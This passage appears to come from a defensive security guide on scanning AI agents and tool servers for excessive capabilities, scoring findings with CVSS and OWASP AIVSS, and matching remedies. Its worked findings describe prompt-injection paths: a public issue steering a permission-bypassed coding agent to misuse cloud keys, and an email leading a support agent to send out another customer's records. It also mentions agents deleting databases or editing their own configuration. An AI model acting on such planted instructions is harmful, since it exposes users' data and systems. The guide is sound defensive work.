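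Dangerous capabilities are also more common than hostile servers, so a scanner's flags for them are more likely to be right. If 20 of 1,000 servers are hostile, a hypothetical scanner with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate produces 16 correct flags and 98 false ones, so 14% of its flags are right. If 170 of the 1,000 are shell-capable, a scanner with the same rates produces 136 correct flags and 83 false ones, so 62% are right. Guo and colleagues found that roughly this share of servers, 17%, had code that mentions operating-system commands, though some of those servers never let an agent choose the command.

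A capability finding also helps against more kinds of attack than a search for hostile servers does. In just over half of the 4,047 sessions that King and colleagues recorded, the harmful instructions came from a file, a web page, the user's own prompt or another source that involved no tampered server. A scanner looking for hostile servers would miss those attacks, but a warning that the agent has an auto-approved shell is relevant wherever the instructions come from.

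Capabilities are easy to detect mainly when the developer has described them accurately. If a tampered tool secretly reads credentials, its description won't mention this, so a scanner that relies on the description will miss both the capability and the intent. Honest developers can also create a capability without knowing it, as with the chart tool that runs its input as code. Other capabilities arise only when tools are combined, as with the test runner and the file editor, or depend on a database account's rights.

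Even a correct capability flag may not help much. Xiong and Zhang's rules found at least one privilege in 85% of readable skills, and a team can't investigate that much of what it runs. It needs to know which capabilities are excessive, and that depends on what each agent is for. The organisation can ask the agent's owner, so intent is easier to judge here than with a hostile server, whose maker can't be expected to answer honestly.

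## What a scan report should say

Each finding in a scan report should name the agent's owner and task as well as the setting or tool that caused concern, so the reader can judge whether the capability is excessive.

| Field | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| Agent and owner | The agent or server, its host application and version, its task, and the person responsible for it |
| Setting or tool | The exact rule, mode or tool name, with its file path or network address |
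| Evidence | The text, code or response behind the finding, with its date |
| How obtained | Declared, inferred from code, or observed live |
| Severity | How much harm the capability could do |
| Confidence | How likely the finding is to be true |
| Remedy | The change that would remove or limit the capability |
| Not checked | Anything relevant that the scanner couldn't examine |

A scan report should give the origin of each fact, because one finding can combine declared, inferred and observed facts. Declared facts come from a tool description or a settings file. They are strong evidence for an approval rule, because the host application acts on the same text, but weak evidence for a sandbox, because a file can describe a container that nobody started. Inferred facts come from tracing source code and hold only for the version the scanner read. Observed facts come from testing a running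 system and hold only for the time of the test and the credentials used.

Padilla's scanner Corvus saves the request it sent and the response it received for each observed fact, so that someone else can repeat the test. If nobody can name an owner, the report should list that as a separate problem, because otherwise the finding won't reach anyone who can fix it.

### "No finding" and "not examined"

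Suppose a scanner covers 200 tool servers, gets a tool list from 150 of them and finds a shell tool on 15. A report that 15 of 200 servers have a shell tool suggests that the other 185 don't, but the scanner examined only 135 of those. Even if it made no mistakes, the true number could be anything from 15 to 65. The 50 unexamined servers may also be atypical, since a server that won't start without its credentials could be one with a lot of access.

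Merging the two results also makes problems seem to disappear. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends scanning networks regularly and comparing each scan with the last, partly because tool servers may change ports. If a server had an open shell last week and timed out this week, a careless comparison would list the shell as fixed. A scanner should close a finding only after it has completed the original check again and got a different result.

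The report needs a separate result for each check, because a scanner may be able to examine one part of an agent and not another. For example, a scanner that reads settings files can establish that approval prompts are off, but not whether a payment system holds large transfers for approval. A result of "no finding" should also include the method, because searching tool descriptions for the word "shell" rules out much less than tracing every parameter through the code.

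### Severity and confidence

Corvus gives each finding a severity, from low to critical, and a separate confidence score from 0 to 100.

| Confidence | Typical evidence | What happens to the finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 85–100 | Corvus confirmed that code ran | Reported and reviewed by hand |
| 71–84 | A large delay in the response, or other strong behavioural evidence | Reported and reviewed by hand |
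| 40–70 | A moderate delay | Reported, and reviewed by hand only at 70 |
| 1–39 | Matching words alone | Left out of the SARIF report |

SARIF, the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format, is a common file format for findings that lets one dashboard or code-review system display results from several scanners. It has standard fields for a finding's rule, location and severity level, and a scanner can add other properties, such as the agent's owner.

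Padilla describes the thresholds as rules of thumb, so a score of 80 doesn't mean that 80% of such findings are right. The bands are still useful because they determine what happens next. Multiplying severity by confidence would lose that information. A possible open shell with severity 10 and confidence 35% would score 3.5, about the same as an almost certain but minor problem with severity 3.7 and confidence 95%. The possible shell needs a quick test, while the minor problem needs someone to decide whether it is worth fixing.

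The cut-off at 40 suits a search for bugs better than a search for capabilities. A suspicious word in a tool's description is poor evidence of a command-injection bug, but a tool named bash_execute very probably runs commands. On this scale, a finding based only on that name would fall below the cut-off and be left out of the report. A capability scanner should list high-severity, low-confidence findings separately for someone to verify.

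### Whether CVSS fits a capability that works as designed

Security teams usually rate vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. For the base score, an assessor records how an attacker reaches the flaw, what access the attacker needs, and how badly the flaw affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. In the current version, 4.0, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High and those of 9.0 and above are Critical, according to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The security company Rapid7 (2023) warns against using the base score alone to assess risk, because it measures severity. Other metrics cover the setting where the software runs, but only the organisation running it can supply them.

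CVSS works reasonably well for a network server that lets anyone run commands, because the missing login is an ordinary vulnerability, but it works badly for a coding agent whose owner has turned off approval prompts. One assessor might find no vulnerability and score the agent 0.0. Another might treat the model's tendency to follow planted instructions as the vulnerability, base the impact rating on everything the shell could do, and score it 9 or higher. CVSS also assumes an attacker, so it has no natural way to score an agent that deletes a database by mistake.

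*SkillVetBench* (2026), which uses a language model to assess agent skills, found a similar gap. Its data-exposure and supply-chain categories scored 1.84 and 2.30 under CVSS, yet both received a "suspicious" verdict because of what the instructions could make an agent do. The same model helped produce both ratings, so the gap shows that the two scales disagree but is weak evidence of which one is right.

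OWASP's AIVSS is a scoring system designed for agents. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. It starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and adds an uplift for the way the agent is set up:

- Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum covers ten properties, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They include acting without human approval, the breadth of the agent's tools, memory that lasts between sessions, and the ability to change its own configuration. The threat multiplier is normally 0.97, which assumes somebody has demonstrated an attack. The mitigation factor is 1 if there are no effective safeguards, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong and tested.

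In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually steers an online assistant into giving inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1 and the factor sum is 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0. Adding the uplift to the CVSS score gives an AIVSS score of 7.1. When most of a score comes from the uplift, as it does here, OWASP recommends limiting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, or adding human oversight, because a patch would leave most of the risk in place. This recommendation is the most useful part of AIVSS for a capability scan because it directs the team to the agent's configuration.

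The scores are less useful. The assistant in that example has no tools and can do little harm, yet AIVSS rates it High. The rating also depends on a debatable half point. OWASP gives the assistant a full point for self-modification because it updates its own goal, but under the scoring guide, an agent that can change only its prompts or configuration gets half a point. Half a point would lower the score to 6.7, which is Medium.

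AIVSS also makes agents harder to rank. CVSS rates three of OWASP's ten examples as Critical, three as High, three as Medium and one as Low. AIVSS rates seven as Critical and three as High, and OWASP advises treating scores within a band as equivalent. These examples assume no effective safeguards. With strong safeguards, no agent can score above 6.7, so the choice of mitigation factor can matter more than the rest of the formula.

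Scores from different versions of AIVSS aren't comparable either. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), an analysis of a payment protocol for agents, used version 0.5, which averages the CVSS and agent scores. In one setup, a threat with a CVSS score of 8.9 came out at 6.3. In version 0.8, it couldn't score below 8.9 unless the assessor gave credit for safeguards. Corvus suggests CVSS 3.1 ratings, which AIVSS doesn't accept.

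A scan report should give a severity band and explain it in a sentence. If it includes an AIVSS score, it should also give the version and the ten factor values, which a reader can check against the agent's settings.

### A report on four systems

Suppose a company scans its three agents and one network tool server on 5 October 2026. The security team ranks the findings by the order of danger described earlier. It reports confidence using Corvus's bands, but has to use its own judgment to choose the band for facts from settings files.

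The first finding is about report-server, an open server with a command tool.

| Field | Finding 1 |
| --- | --- |
| Agent and owner | report-server, which produces sales reports. No owner found, but the data team pays for the machine. |
| Setting or tool | The tool run_command, which accepts any command and requires no login. |
| Evidence | On 5 October, a harmless command sent from outside the company's network returned the name of the server's account, which has administrator rights. |
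| How obtained | Tool, access and account observed live. Contents of the machine declared by the data team. |
| Severity | Critical. Anyone on the internet can control a machine that holds every customer's sales figures. |
| Confidence | 85–100 |
| Remedy | Block outside access today, require a login, and replace run_command with a separate tool for each report. |
| Not checked | Whether anyone has already misused the server, and which other machines it can reach. |

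The second is about issue-fixer, a coding agent that runs with prompts off.

| Field | Finding 2 |
| --- | --- |
| Agent and owner | issue-fixer, which repairs bugs that strangers report on GitHub. It runs in Claude Code 2.1.283 on the laptop of its owner, a senior developer. |
| Setting or tool | Starting mode bypassPermissions, in .claude/settings.json in the owner's home directory. The owner can change it. |
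| Evidence | The settings file, the agent's task description, and cloud keys in the environment that the agent inherits. The laptop has no managed settings and no sandbox. |
| How obtained | Mode and task declared. Keys and missing sandbox observed on the laptop. |
| Severity | Critical. Instructions in a public issue could lead the agent to run any command and use the keys to copy or delete cloud data. |
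| Confidence | 71–84 |
| Remedy | Move the agent to a container without cloud keys, limit its network access, and restore prompts for actions outside the container. |
| Not checked | Whether the owner changes the mode during sessions, and exactly what the keys permit. |

The third is about support-agent, which answers customers without supervision.

| Field | Finding 3 |
| --- | --- |
| Agent and owner | support-agent, which answers customers' email. The head of customer support owns it. |
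| Setting or tool | read_mail, query_customers and send_reply, all set to run without approval in the host application. |
| Evidence | The tool list and approval settings. query_customers accepts any customer's number, and the code of send_reply has no approval step. |
| How obtained | Tools and approval settings declared. Missing approval step inferred from code. |
| Severity | High. An email could lead the agent to send its writer another customer's records, and nobody can take them back. |
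| Confidence | 40–70 |
| Remedy | Limit query_customers to the records of the customer who wrote, and hold replies that contain account details for a person to approve. |
| Not checked | Whether the mail system holds outgoing replies for approval. |

The last is about test-writer, a coding agent that asks for approval and runs in a sandbox.

| Field | Finding 4 |
| --- | --- |
| Agent and owner | test-writer, which writes and runs tests for the company's web shop. The web team's lead owns it. |
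| Setting or tool | A shell in Claude Code's Manual mode, inside a disposable container with no production credentials. |
| Evidence | The settings files contain no broad allow rules. From inside the container, test attempts to contact an unapproved address and to write outside the project folder both failed. |
| How obtained | Mode and rules declared. Container limits observed live. |
| Severity | Low. The task needs a shell, and a bad command could damage only a copy of the code. |
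| Confidence | 85–100 |
| Remedy | None now. Scan again if the mode, container or credentials change. |
| Not checked | Whether the developer reads the prompts, and whether the agent can change its own settings files. |

The lower confidence in support-agent's finding doesn't change its rank, but it means somebody should next ask the mail administrator whether the system holds replies until a person approves them. If it holds every reply, the severity falls.

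### How one changed setting alters the ranking

Now suppose the data team makes report-server require a login. The only program with a login is a reporting agent that runs each night and reads nothing from outside the company.

| System | Rank and severity before | Rank and severity after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| report-server | 1, Critical | 3, Medium |
| issue-fixer | 2, Critical | 1, Critical |
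| support-agent | 3, High | 2, High |
| test-writer | 4, Low | 4, Low |

The server can still run any command as an administrator, so it stays above test-writer, but an outsider can no longer use it directly. The CVSS score changes much less. In OWASP's examples, a flaw that gives full control of one machine scores 9.3 if the attacker needs no account and 8.7 if they need an ordinary one. The server would still be rated High, because the base score doesn't account for the fact that only one program has a login.

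Before lowering the severity, the scanner should repeat its test from outside and confirm the server refuses it. It should also rank the whole fleet again at each scan. If someone later gave issue-fixer a login to report-server, instructions in a public issue could lead to commands on both machines, even though report-server itself had not changed.

### The case for a single letter grade

A manager with hundreds of findings may reasonably want one grade for the whole fleet to track improvement, and a grade can help a developer choose between two tool servers. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) proposes an overall risk score for each server's source code, based on how severe its weaknesses are and how often they occur. But that score would be the same whether the server ran in an empty container or under an administrator's account.

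Averaging a fleet's grades can hide its worst problem. Suppose a Critical finding means an F (0 points), High a D (1), Medium a C (2), Low a B (3) and no finding an A (4). Before the login change, the four systems average 1 point, a D. Adding twelve harmless agents, each with an A, raises the average to 3.25, a B, while anyone on the internet can still run commands on report-server. OWASP advises against averaging AIVSS scores because the gap from 5 to 6 doesn't represent the same difference in harm as the gap from 9 to 10.

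Grading the fleet by its worst finding avoids this, but the grade then stays at F until someone fixes the last Critical problem, so it doesn't show partial progress. A short count, such as "two Critical, one High, one Low, seven items not checked", is nearly as easy to read and leaves out less. If managers insist on a letter grade, it should reflect the worst finding and appear beside the count.

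### Matching remedies to findings

Most of the remedies in these findings appear in the NSA's guidance or in NVIDIA's January 2026 guidance on coding agents. An administrator can enforce some of them across the fleet, while others depend on the tool's maintainer.

| Remedy | Where it applies | Central enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the tool | run_command on report-server | Yes for network servers behind a gateway |
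| Narrow the rule | issue-fixer's approval mode | Yes if the host application has managed settings |
| Add authentication | report-server | Yes for network servers behind a shared proxy |
| Sandbox the agent | issue-fixer | Yes on machines the company manages |
| Restrict outbound access | issue-fixer | Yes, through a company proxy or software on each machine |
| Add a checkpoint | support-agent | Partly |

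Removing a tool follows from the NSA's advice to deny a server any access it doesn't need. The agency also recommends logging every tool call, including who made it and with what arguments. If the logs show no calls to a tool for months, it is easier to persuade the owner to give it up.

To narrow an agent's permission rules, NVIDIA recommends company-wide lists of forbidden files and network addresses that no user can override, even by approving an action. The agent can then work freely in its own project folder and use a few permitted resources outside it. Anything else needs approval each time. NVIDIA considers it inadequate to approve an action once and let the agent repeat it, as a saved "don't ask again" rule does.

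Even with authentication, a caller may have too much power. The NSA notes that many tool servers that require a login still don't set separate permissions for reading, creating, changing and deleting. On report-server, the nightly agent needs to produce reports but doesn't need to delete anything.

NVIDIA recommends enforcing a sandbox through the operating system, because the host application can't control what a program does once it has started. The NSA names tools for this, including AppContainers on Windows and AppArmor and SELinux on Linux. NVIDIA also considers it mandatory to block an agent from changing its own configuration files, even with the user's approval, because commands in those files often run outside the sandbox. So the unchecked item in test-writer's finding is worth following up, despite its Low severity.

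The NSA and NVIDIA both recommend restricting outbound connections. The NSA suggests a filtering proxy or software that detects sensitive data leaving the network. NVIDIA adds that sandboxed programs should be able to look up internet addresses only through trusted servers, since the lookups themselves can carry data out. For issue-fixer, NVIDIA's advice to keep secrets such as the cloud keys away from the agent is at least as important, because it prevents the agent from misusing them.

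A sandbox or network filter would do little to make support-agent safer, because it reads records and sends email through channels it is supposed to use. A human checkpoint on replies would help, and an administrator can require one if the mail system supports it, but the administrator can't make the reviewer read each reply carefully. Limiting query_customers to the records of the person who emailed would prevent the leak without relying on a reviewer, provided the tool verifies who that person is. The team that maintains the tool has to build that check, because it depends on how the company matches email addresses to customer accounts.
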